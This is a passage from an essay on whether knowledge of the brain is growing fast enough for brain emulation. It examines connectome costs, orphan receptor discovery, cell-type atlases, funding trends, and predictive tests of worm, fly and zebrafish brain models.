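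| Mouse, Schons in 2025 | $200–300 million for the first, $50–75 million for later ones | Software does nearly all the correction |
| Mouse, Schons in 2026 | About $100 million over five years | Expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER all work at scale |
| Human, Schons in 2026 | About $100 billion for the first | A thousand times the cost of a mouse |

The first row comes from Schons's account of the Wellcome report. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a correction cost of "upwards of $1 billion", so even the starting point is uncertain. Schons's 2026 essay also gives two cost estimates for a mouse, $100 million in one place and the low hundreds of millions for a first connectome in another.

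Nearly all of the difference between the older and newer estimates comes from the cost of correction. An 84-fold gain would reduce that cost from $7–21 billion to about $80–250 million, and a 27-fold gain would reduce it to about $260–780 million. With imaging at the Wellcome price, the total would be between about $280 million and $1.1 billion. A $100 million connectome therefore requires cheaper imaging as well as better software.

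The figure for the human brain is much less reliable. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but about 2,400 times the volume, and imaging time depends on volume. One electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels a second would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in a decade would take about 19,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy would also be difficult, because a human brain enlarged 24-fold in each dimension would weigh about 19 tonnes.

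Even at PATHFINDER's rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, correcting a map of a human brain would take about nine million person-years and cost some $180 billion at $10 an hour. That alone is more than Schons's estimate for the whole project, so the estimate depends on software needing far less human help than it does now. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

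### Wiring maps as a counterexample

Over the long record, computing has so far grown faster than the mapping of brain wiring. The size of the largest complete connectome has doubled every 4.4 years and the cost per neuron has halved every 5.3 years, while comparable gains in computing have taken about two years. Connectomes therefore don't support Kurzweil's expectation that brain data would keep pace with computing, though they might look like the best evidence for it.

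The next few years could reverse that. If mapping cost $1 per neuron in 2030, it would have improved more than twice as fast as the price-performance of computing. The best test would be a proofread connectome of a whole mouse, or of a large part of one, published with its full cost. Another fly connectome would be less informative, because proofreading mammalian neurons is what makes the large projects expensive.

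Even then, mapping would be a counterexample only for brain data. Connectomes do add some component knowledge. Researchers mapping the male fly identified new cell types and found that about 95% of the cells in the brain are common to both sexes. But each additional map of the same species adds less. Ten worm connectomes contain about ten times as much data as one and help researchers see how individuals differ, but most of the cells and connections in the tenth are already known from the first. Like the first, the tenth also omits the strength of each synapse.

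More wiring data would still help emulation directly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives the shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. If mapping becomes cheap, scanning is less likely to be the last thing an emulation project waits for. That would weaken the case that data are holding emulation back, and the delay would more likely come from not knowing how the mapped parts behave.

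## How to count growth in biological knowledge

Modellers need to know what the parts of a brain do as well as how they are wired. This knowledge has no natural unit, so researchers have tried counting the parts biologists discover, the papers and ideas they publish, and their results per researcher or per dollar. Most of these counts have grown far more slowly than computing power. The main exception is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than the cost of computing for several years.

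### Signalling molecules and their receptors

Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the discovery dates of 39 neurotransmitters and neuromodulators, or families of them, from acetylcholine in the 1920s to ghrelin around 2000. The points lay roughly on a straight line or a shallow S-curve, with about one discovery every two years. The plot probably missed some discoveries after 2000, so growth may look slower at the end than it was. Their roadmap also cites a 2006 list of 272 signalling molecules with known receptors, so the plot covered only a small share of the molecules and may mostly show when biologists found the famous ones.

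The number of parts discovered in a finite set tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Discoveries come slowly while methods are poor, then speed up, then slow down again when few parts are left. A late slowdown can therefore mean that the list is nearly complete, but a forecaster can't tell without knowing how many parts remain.

That number is known for one important group of parts. Most neuromodulators act on G protein-coupled receptors, proteins in the cell membrane that start a chain of reactions inside the cell when a matching molecule binds to them on the outside. The human genome encodes about 800 of these receptors, roughly half of which serve the senses. Biologists call a receptor an orphan if they have not established which of the body's own molecules activates it.

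In 2003 there were 150 to 200 orphans, and by the roadmap's figures, biologists were matching 7 or 8 a year. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that every orphan would have a match within about 20 years and the work would reveal about 50 more transmitters. If biologists had kept matching 7 or 8 a year from 2008, they would have matched about 135 by the end of 2026, leaving 15 to 65 unmatched.

In fact, many more orphans remain. Jobe and Vijayan (2024), in *Orphan G protein-coupled receptors*, estimate that about 30% of the roughly 400 receptors outside the sense of smell are orphans, which is about 120. *Orphan peptide and G protein‐coupled receptor signalling in alcohol use disorder* counts more than 100 and reports that almost half of the orphans are active in the brain. The total has therefore fallen by between 30 and 100 since 2003, or 1.4 to 4.8 a year.

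The official list is stricter than a count of published claims. A committee of the International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology accepts a match only when independent laboratories have reproduced it and the molecule plausibly reaches the receptor in the body at a high enough concentration. *International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. CXXII. Applying an objective evaluation* (Alexander, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reviews the orphans in class A, the largest family of these receptors.

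| Status in May 2026 | Class A orphans |
|---|---|
| Strong case for a match | 10 |
| Candidate molecule, but not enough confirmation | 32 |
| No candidate from the body | 25 |
| Left to other subcommittees | 17 |
| Total | 84 |

If one published report were enough to count as a match, 42 of the 67 receptors the panel assessed would already have one. The forecast looks better by that standard, but still fails. The looser standard would also count mistakes. Several laboratories reported that a lipid called S1P activates the receptors GPR3, GPR6 and GPR12, but later tests did not reproduce the effect. A count of first reports never falls, even when biologists stop believing some of the matches.

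Comparing lists from different years doesn't give a reliable rate either. Laschet, Dupuis and Hanson counted 91 class A orphans in *The G Protein-Coupled Receptors deorphanization landscape*, about a decade after the roadmap. *Novel approaches leading towards peptide GPCR de‐orphanisation* counted 84 in 2020, the same total as in 2026. But the 2020 count left out genes that are probably broken in humans, and the 2026 list includes at least one of these, GPR33.

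The yearly number of new matches is more informative. According to Jobe and Vijayan, it peaked at about ten in the late 1990s and early 2000s. By 2008, the year of the roadmap, other researchers had noticed a decline. Laschet and colleagues extended the count by ten years and found that the rate had levelled off at a historic low. They suggest that biologists had already found the easy matches. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins has since become available, but some entries on the list are still unmatched.

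Sandberg and Bostrom went wrong by extending a straight line from near the steepest part of an S-shaped curve. If the number of orphan receptors fell from 175 in 2003 to 110 in 2024 and keeps falling at the same proportional rate, about 55 will remain around 2055. Some may never have a match because they work without any outside signal, but no experiment can prove that an unknown molecule doesn't exist.

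Emulation might not require matching every receptor to its signalling molecule, but it requires knowing more than the match for the receptors that matter. Biologists identified the orexins, two signalling molecules in the brain, in 1998 and named them after the Greek word for appetite. Later work showed that they are important in sleep, and a drug that blocks their receptors became available to patients with insomnia in 2014. A chart of discoveries would show the orexins as one point at 1998. A modeller would also need to know how much of each orexin a neuron releases, how far it spreads and how strongly it changes the firing of the cells it reaches. Sandberg and Bostrom called such quantitative models a sizeable challenge.

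### Ion channels and cell types

The genome also limits the number of ion channel genes. In 2008 the roadmap reported 71 human subunits for channels that open when a molecule binds to them, and at least 143 genes in the family of channels that respond to voltage. A count of new channel genes would soon flatten because few remained to find.

There are many more kinds of channel than channel genes. Several subunits join to make one channel, other proteins modify it, and cells can build different versions of a subunit from the same gene. If a channel consists of four subunits and eight kinds can mix freely, there are 330 possible compositions, ignoring the order of the subunits. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that such variation produces at least ten times as many channels as there are genes. Each could open and close at a different speed, so even with a complete list of genes, researchers would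 still have many channels to measure.

For whole cells, the most impressive recent counts come from sequencing RNA, the working copies that a cell makes of its active genes. Researchers group cells with similar RNA into clusters and treat each cluster as a possible cell type. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sequenced about 7 million mouse brain cells, kept 4 million good profiles and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. It grouped the clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes.

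Any of those four numbers could serve as "the number of cell types in the mouse brain". To test the groups, Yao and colleagues withheld a fifth of the cells at a time and had software assign them to groups based on their gene activity. Typical accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters, so the finest divisions are the least certain. A historical chart would have to use one level throughout, because otherwise a decision to divide cells more finely would look like a sudden increase in knowledge.

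*A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the list of cell types has outgrown measurements of what the cells do. It linked 5,274 gene-based clusters to 458 types defined by a neuron's shape and electrical behaviour, using patch-sequencing, in which an experimenter records a neuron's electrical responses, collects its RNA and reconstructs its shape. The two patch-sequencing datasets it used contained about 1,000 neurons, all from the mouse's visual and motor cortex.

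Yao and colleagues therefore had about 4,000 gene profiles for every neuron in those patch-sequencing datasets. Even if each of the 1,000 neurons belonged to a different cluster, four fifths of the clusters would have no example in the datasets. Verasztó and colleagues filled the gaps by estimating how likely a neuron with a given gene profile is to have a given shape and firing pattern. These estimates help a modeller choose a starting point, but they don't replace measurements of the missing types.

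A modest sample of each type may be enough, because neurons with similar gene activity often have similar shapes and electrical properties. Some results may also carry over between species. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, based on 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans and two kinds of monkey, identified 61 cell types that also exist in mice. The basal ganglia help control movement and learning. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes plans to classify cell types across the whole human brain.

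### Papers and ideas

Papers are easy to count, and their number has grown exponentially for a long time. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined several publication databases and found average growth of 4.1% a year, or a doubling time of 17.3 years. The price-performance of computing doubles eight or nine times in that period.

The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) includes a map of nearly 350,000 abstracts from leading neuroscience journals over 50 years, but a total doesn't give a growth rate, so it can't show whether neuroscience has grown faster or slower than science as a whole. About half of the neuroscientists in its survey thought the field was becoming more fragmented, and gave the volume of research as one reason. More papers can make the results harder to put together.

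A paper is also a poor unit of knowledge. One group reported that a protein called CXCL17 activates GPR35, an orphan receptor, meaning one with no confirmed natural activator. Two later studies contradicted that report, so after three papers the receptor's natural activator was still unconfirmed.

In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević wanted a measure that would not rise merely because journals published more. Drawing on 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, she counted the distinct phrases in the titles of equally large batches from different years. The number of distinct phrases grew much more slowly than the number of articles, and its periods of growth did not coincide with surges in publication. Articles by large teams also covered a narrower range of ideas than the same number by small teams. *Science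 of science*, by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018), cites this work as evidence that the number of ideas grows linearly while the number of papers grows exponentially.

Counting the distinct phrases in batches of fixed size is a good way to find periods when papers multiplied without much new subject matter. It is less reliable for measuring how fast ideas grow in number, because each batch can hold only so many distinct phrases. Even if scientists mentioned every concept equally often, a random draw of 10,000 mentions could include at most 10,000 concepts, however many existed.

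| Concepts in use | Distinct concepts in the sample |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,321 |
| 20,000 | 7,869 |
| 40,000 | 8,848 |
| 80,000 | 9,400 |

The number of concepts doubles three times, but the count rises by less than half, and by less with each doubling. Real concepts vary enormously in popularity, so the actual numbers would differ. But such a count can grow slowly even while the number of ideas grows exponentially, so its slow growth doesn't show whether knowledge grows linearly.

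### Results per researcher and per dollar

Another approach is to measure progress per researcher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divides the growth rate of a technology by the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But by the mid-2010s, keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher had halved about every ten years.

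They found declines in medicine too. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, the gain had fallen to just over one year.

Drug development shows a similar trend. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. *Accelerating the Orphan GPCR Pipeline* lists several proposed causes: new drugs have to compete with a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies have spent more on screening methods that bring diminishing returns. The first two would reduce approvals even if companies understood biology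 better every year, so approvals per dollar are weak evidence about knowledge.

The halving times for chips and drugs are close, but Bloom and colleagues used the percentage growth in transistors, while Scannell and colleagues counted drugs. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, a two-million-fold increase, so productivity measured in transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. A comparison of Eroom's law with Moore's law has to use percentages for both or absolute numbers for both.

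These studies are more useful for showing how much of computing's rapid growth came from added research effort. If only as many people worked on chips as in the early 1970s, but each achieved as little as a researcher in the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip would take about 36 years to double instead of two, which a neuroscientist would not have thought especially fast.

The same problem affects the receptor counts. Jobe and Vijayan attribute the peak in matches partly to industry funding, along with new screening methods and the sequencing of the human genome. Laschet and colleagues thought that excitement about orphan receptors had since faded, and that researchers tended to stick with familiar receptors because they already had the tools to study them. So some of the later slowdown may be due to less work on orphan receptors rather than harder problems. Nobody has published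 a count of matches per researcher that would separate these two explanations.

### Funding for neuroscience

Neuroscience funding has also grown, though the increase is small compared with that in computing. In *Establishing a baseline*, Mesa (2025) added up neuroscience grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the field. These grants rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, and from 17.3% to 28.4% of NIH funding for outside researchers.

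Neuroscience funding grew 5.9% a year before inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 46% over those years, so the real increase was about 1.7-fold, or 3.4% a year. By comparison, spending on AI chips grew 16-fold in less than three years. Concern about diseases of old age probably drove part of the increase in neuroscience funding. The funding figures include trials of dementia drugs, but a modeller may not learn from such a trial how any type of neuron responds.

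Funding for new tools and large maps has been less stable. The budget of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which pays for much of the work on cell atlases and mammalian connectomes, rose from about $100 million at the start to $680 million in 2023. It then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Most of the fall was in supplementary payments, which the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had set for each year through 2026.

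The Society for Neuroscience (2026) reports that Congress raised the BRAIN Initiative's budget to $429 million for 2026, but $195 million of this is the last payment under the Cures Act. Without new money, the 2027 budget would be about $234 million, roughly a third of the 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million to fill the gap.

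The number of projects can fall even when the total budget does not. The NIH has begun to pay for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year, so each new grant uses more of the current budget. The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* links this change to the drop in awards. The practice continues under the 2026 budget, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026) warns that it could limit the number of new awards again. Fewer laboratories can start new projects as a result, but the money for existing grants is not lost, so a 37% drop in awards does not imply a 37% drop in research.

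The assumption that neuroscience funding will keep growing as before is less safe now than it was in 2023, at least in the United States.

### The falling cost of DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing shows that a biological technology can improve faster than computers. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *The real cost of sequencing* that the cost of sequencing fell roughly in line with Moore's law in the decade before 2008. New machines that read many DNA fragments at once then made it fall faster. The cost of one person's genome fell from $340,000 in 2008 to $4,200 in 2015, an 81-fold drop, or one halving every 1.1 years.

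The early part of that fall was even steeper. In *Sequencing the Connectome*, Zador, Dubnau and colleagues (2012) report that the cost fell 1,000-fold between January 2008 and July 2011, which they describe as 15-fold a year. They count the period as two and a half years, but it was three and a half, so the correct rate is about sevenfold a year. They warned that such a pace could not last, and it slowed. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost at about $500 per genome in 2022. From 2015 to 2022, the cost halved about every 2.3 years, close to the usual pace of improvement in computing.

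Muir and colleagues explain such histories as a series of S-shaped curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and a long exponential trend continues only if a new technology takes over in time. Sequencing got one very large boost from a new technology. A forecast based only on progress from 2008 to 2011 would have badly overestimated later progress.

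According to Muir and colleagues, the quoted prices also generally cover little or none of the later analysis needed to learn anything from a genome, and this analysis takes up a growing share of a project's budget as sequencing gets cheaper.

The receptors are a fair test of Linden's complaint that sequencing had brought few insights, because sequencing the genome revealed nearly all the receptors at once. Between 2008 and 2015, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 81-fold, while the number of new matches each year stayed near its historic low. This supports Linden, since cheaper sequencing did not make this kind of component knowledge grow faster.

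Linden was roughly right about how slowly biologists learn what a part does, but the cell atlases show that he was too pessimistic about how quickly they could learn which parts exist. Biologists used RNA sequencing to classify cells across the whole mouse brain, which they could hardly have done by examining neurons one at a time under a microscope. This is a gain in component knowledge, since a modeller can use a neuron's type to guess its properties.

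Cheap sequencing could also help map the brain's wiring. Zador and colleagues proposed giving every neuron its own DNA barcode, using a virus to carry barcodes across synapses, and then joining and sequencing the barcodes of connected cells. At 2011 prices, they estimated that sequencing the connections of a mouse's cortex would cost $48,000, and those of a fruit fly's brain $1. These figures covered only sequencing. The virus was toxic to neurons, and it had to cross exactly one synapse. The steps other than sequencing have held the project back, and fourteen years later the large connectomes still come from electron microscopes.

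### Interactions among parts

Even a complete list of parts, with the behaviour of each, would leave out what they do together. Koch quantified this form of the complexity brake in a 2012 article. A set of 1,000 parts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A set of 2,000 parts contains about four times as many pairs and eight times as many groups of three. If biologists doubled a list of parts every ten years, the number of pairs to check would double every five.

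One of Koch's examples was the sending side of a synapse, which contains about 1,000 kinds of protein. He estimated that analysing all their possible interactions would take about 2,000 years. The number of ways to divide 1,000 things into groups has 1,928 digits. Even if the number of combinations laboratories could test grew tenfold every year, testing them all would take about 1,900 years.

But very few of the possible interactions occur. The roadmap cites an estimate of 650,000 interactions between human proteins. If there are about 20,000 kinds of protein, they form 200 million possible pairs, so only about 0.3% of the pairs interact. Zador and colleagues estimate that a typical neuron in the mouse cortex connects to about 1,000 of its 100 million possible partners, or 0.001%. If each part interacts with only a limited number of others, the number of interactions grows in proportion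 to the number of parts, and exponential improvement in laboratory methods could catch up with it.

The number of interactions a modeller must measure depends partly on how finely biologists classify the cells. The 338 subclasses in the mouse atlas give about 114,000 possible pairs of a sending and a receiving type. The atlas's 5,322 clusters give 28 million, almost 250 times as many pairs from only 16 times as many types. Most of these pairs probably never form a synapse, and many that do may follow the same rule. Koch's argument is therefore a reason to use the coarsest classification that still predicts how the cells behave.

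Relying on lists of receptors and their activating molecules can also mean missing what a receptor does. The 2026 review lists the receptor GPR50 as an orphan because it has no confirmed activating molecule. But Laschet and colleagues describe evidence that GPR50 binds to one of the receptors for the hormone melatonin and stops melatonin from binding there. A model that paired each receptor with the molecule that activates it would leave out that effect.

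## How to test knowledge by what brain models predict

Building a brain model and testing its predictions measures knowledge more directly than counting known receptors and cell types, because those lists can grow for decades without showing whether a model made from the parts would work. Modellers fit the model to some measurements of an animal, then score it on measurements they kept back.

A model's prediction score is closer to what emulation needs than any count of parts or papers, because an emulation has to behave as the brain would in situations nobody has recorded. The score also excludes facts that don't affect predictions. For example, a newly discovered ion channel adds one to a count of channels, but it changes the score only if adding it to the model changes the predictions. However, a model can predict well for the wrong reasons, and researchers have not repeated any one test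 for long enough to show how fast knowledge is growing.

### Activity, behaviour and interventions

Modellers can test a brain model by checking whether it predicts the activity of recorded neurons. They can also put the model in a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's, or check whether it predicts what happens when an experimenter interferes with the brain. Experimenters usually do this with optogenetics, in which they give neurons light-sensitive proteins and then switch chosen cells on or off with light.

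Behaviour is the weakest evidence that a model works like a real brain. *The digital sphinx* describes a fly's body that walks using a worm's wiring, so walking like a fly doesn't show that a model works like a fly's brain.

Predicting activity is harder, but it can't always separate a right model from a wrong one. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, either because A drives B or because a third neuron drives both. Models of the two cases predict the recordings equally well. But if an experimenter silences A, the first model predicts that B will stop firing and the second predicts that B will keep firing.

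Even with good tests, predictive scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model may need nearly all its parts to be right before it predicts anything, so its score could stay near zero for years while biologists learn a lot. The score can also rise when nobody has learned any biology, because a faster computer lets modellers fit a more flexible model to the same recordings. Growth in the score therefore partly reflects the growth in computing power it is being compared with.

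### The worm since 1986

Since biologists published the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, computers have been powerful enough to model those neurons, and modellers have mainly lacked information about the worm. Limited computing power did hinder the mapping itself. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the biologists tried in the 1970s to trace neurons with a machine that had 64 kilobytes of memory, then resorted to coloured pens and printed images.

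The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, channels that connect two cells electrically. It did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit, or how strong they are.

The map also didn't show how each cell responds electrically. Biologists can measure this by pressing a fine glass pipette against a cell, but in a worm they first have to cut through its tough outer layer and hold it still, and they can record only a few cells at a time. Such recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so modellers in OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to estimate many values from related channels in other species. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes. They signal by smoothly raising or lowering their voltage, so the threshold rule that modellers use for spiking neurons is wrong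 for them.

Neuropeptides were also missing. These are small protein fragments that neurons release, and they can act on cells that have no synapse with the releasing neuron. The worm makes more than 300 of them and has about 150 receptors for them.

Measurements published in 2023 filled part of these gaps. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the 90,902 possible pairs of a sending and a receiving neuron. Signals often did not travel as predicted from the wiring, because some passed outside the synapses.

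In the same year, Beets and colleagues reported 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor it activates. Some neuropeptides activate several receptors, and some receptors respond to several neuropeptides. Biologists have been matching only a few human orphan receptors a year, but the worm results show that this kind of knowledge about components can also jump when someone tests a whole family of molecules at once. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

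| Worm model | What it contains | What it reproduces | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm, from 2011 | The wiring map, ion channels and a body | Basic crawling | In the version described in 2018, the body sent no signals back to the neurons |
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136 neurons divided into compartments, 14 types of ion channel and a body | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical | More than half of the neurons, and all other behaviours |
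| Simeon and colleagues, 2024 | Artificial networks trained on recordings of 284 worms | Neural activity for up to about 20 seconds | No wiring, senses or body |

BAAIWorm is the most complete attempt at emulation among these, but much of it is inferred. Its makers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others parameters according to their function. They set the synapses by tuning the network until its activity resembled recordings from real worms. The correlations between its neurons then differed from the real ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because of this tuning, the error probably measures how well the model was fitted to the data rather than how well it predicts.

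The behaviour is also a small part of what a worm does. Real worms search for food when it disappears, learn which smells accompany food, return to temperatures they prefer, and sleep.

Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and trained their networks to predict the second half of each recording from patterns in the first. Doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57 for the type of network that gained most from extra data. Zanichelli and colleagues use this result to estimate that predicting 180 time steps instead of 20 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

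Their calculation seems to assume that a forecast nine times as long needs an error nine times as small. Since 1.57<sup>4.87</sup> is about 9, the data would have to double 4.87 times, a 29-fold increase. This estimate is probably too optimistic. If small errors grow exponentially, as in a chaotic system, making the error nine times as small only adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast, and 8,400 worms would not be enough.

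The lack of an emulation is fairly weak evidence that knowledge of the brain grows slowly, because for much of the time since 1986 biologists lacked the instruments they needed. They first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005, and for years afterwards they had trouble tracking the animal's individual neurons because it bends as it moves. The work has also received little funding, and no institute has taken charge of it.

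The worm may also be a difficult animal to start with. It relies heavily on signals outside synapses, so modelling a fly or a fish could require less knowledge per neuron. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with recordings from another may not match any real worm.

### Whole-brain models of the fruit fly

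Fly modellers started later and had better maps. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2019) describes an early whole-brain model called Flysim. Its makers placed more than 20,000 neurons from an image database in a standard fly brain, and used the distances and contacts between cells to estimate where the synapses were. The model was less prone to runaway activity than a version with random wiring. This was a weak test, but it showed that even rough wiring data made the model more realistic.

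Shiu and colleagues built their 2024 model from the far better FlyWire map. The model contains more than 127,000 simple spiking neurons, representing about 90% of the neurons in the fly's brain. As is usual, they estimated each connection's sign from its neurotransmitter and its strength from its synapse count. They did not measure how individual neurons respond, and they left out neuromodulators.

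Despite these simplifications, the model correctly reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming, Schons reports. Researchers modelling the worm had a complete map for decades without comparable success. This may be because fly neurons mostly spike and the path from a taste neuron to the mouth muscles is short, so the wiring largely determines what happens along it. Learning and courtship depend more on changing synapses and the fly's internal state, so success with feeding is weak evidence that the model can predict them.

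The percentage of a brain model's predictions that are confirmed can be misleading if many of them were easy. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons respond to sugar. A model that predicts no response from any neuron is right about 90 of them but finds none of the 10 that respond. It would be fairer to report separately how many of the responding neurons the model found and how many of the responses it predicted were wrong.

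Later projects have given fly models a body. Eon Systems' virtual fly of March 2026 could walk and groom, but its body already contained the routines for both. NeuroMechFly, another virtual fly, walks, grooms and flies using controllers inspired by biology, and as of late 2025 its makers had not yet connected it to a model of the fly's neurons. How such a fly moves is mainly evidence about its body and controllers. To find out what a brain model contributes, researchers could run the same body with the real wiring, with shuffled wiring and with no brain model. Only the differences between those runs would be evidence for the brain model.

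### ZAPBench and the zebrafish

*ZAPBench* is the closest thing to a standard test for models of a whole vertebrate brain. It uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one zebrafish larva, made while the fish experienced nine conditions, such as moving stripes, flashes and darkness. A model receives about four seconds or four minutes of activity and predicts each neuron's activity over the next half minute. The model's score is the average size of its errors, so lower is better.

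The test includes two baselines that require almost no knowledge of the brain. The first predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The second predicts that each neuron will respond as it did, on average, when the fish saw the same part of the same display earlier.

When models had four seconds of activity and had to predict half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline. With four minutes of activity, the models did beat it, but a simple model that treated every neuron separately scored about as well as models that could combine information from all of them. A good score on the four-minute version therefore doesn't show that a model has captured how neurons affect one another.

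The best of the original models, at least with four seconds of activity, worked directly on the microscope's video. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* that its error one step ahead was about 8 percentage points lower than the best separate-neuron model's. The video model's average error was 0.027, on a scale from −0.25 to 1.5. Quiet neurons are easy to predict, so this small error means little without a baseline.

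To test where the improvement came from, Immer and colleagues also moved each neuron's signal to a random position in the brain. The error rose by about 2%, from 0.0267 to 0.0272, so the model used the neurons' arrangement but gained little from it.

Training the model first on recordings of eight other fish did not help, although 14% more data from the same fish reduced the error by 1.5%. Knowledge of how zebrafish neurons work ought to carry over from one fish to the next. Immer and colleagues suspect that differences in signal and noise between the recordings may have hidden any benefit, but the model may instead have learned mostly about this one recording.

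The scores improved within months. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers describe a system in which a language model writes a program, scores it, and keeps rewriting the more promising versions. One of its programs beat every original model except on forecasts one step ahead, where a second program scored best. Each program trained in less than two hours on a single graphics chip, while the video model had needed 36 hours on 16 more powerful ones.

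The researchers then had the system use equations for the ion channels in each neuron. The best program of this kind did not beat the video model and was about as good as the ordinary forecasting methods. So the models that improved the scores did not represent the biology. The improvement came entirely from better software, without any new measurements of the fish.

### A test with a known answer

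*ZAPBench* can't show whether a model with a low error has found the true circuit of a real fish, because nobody knows that circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated zebrafish that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. The models had to predict the activity of 36 units in its circuit, and the researchers knew every connection.

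They first scored the true circuit, giving it past activity but no information about what the fish was seeing. It did worse than assuming that every unit would stay at its recent average. Without input, the circuit's activity died away, whereas in the simulated fish the moving stripes kept it going. A correct model can therefore fail a prediction test that leaves out something the brain was responding to. In a real fish, that could include smells, sounds and touch.

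When the visual input was included, a search like Google's found a program whose errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. But the program used a memory of its own in place of the effect of the senses. Its internal connections were mostly wrong, and it failed on a pattern of motion that was not in its training data.

Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the search information about which units were connected, but not how strongly. The best program now worked on the new pattern, and it recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths. Its error in the connections was less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's.

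This supports the use of wiring maps in brain models, but the conditions were very favourable. The search also used hints about how the circuit was organised, and the recordings were noise-free and covered every unit. The same test should become possible on a real brain with the *ZAPBench* fish, whose brain the team has also imaged with an electron microscope. By March 2025 they had provisionally matched about 45,000 cells between the two sets of images.

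### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

A lack of money could explain why the worm's modellers fell short, but the largest projects on mammals were well funded. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but notes that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's roughly 210 million.

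These models also lacked a real animal's wiring. Collins explains that the Human Brain Project filled virtual pieces of cortex with cells of each type at the density known for each layer, then connected them in patterns typical of that layer. Researchers can learn about cortex in general from such a model, but it can't emulate a particular rat. Collins doubted that the method would accurately reproduce even an insect's behaviour.

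The projects are fairly good evidence that money and supercomputers could not make up for missing measurements, but poor evidence about how fast knowledge grows, because they started long before anyone had mapped even a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Collins thought emulating an insect within about 20 years was more realistic, and hoped success would persuade people to fund work on larger brains.

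### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscientists' methods might not reveal how a brain works even with perfect data. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested those methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor of the 1970s. It has about 3,500 transistors and ran early video games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip, so they could record every transistor at every moment. They looked for correlations between transistors and for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen. They also removed transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Removing certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong. Those transistors performed simple operations that were not specific to that game, but a neuroscientist who reasoned as people often do about brain damage might have called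 them Donkey Kong transistors. Lueckmann and colleagues summarise the result as showing that standard methods of analysis can fail to recover a system's known logic.

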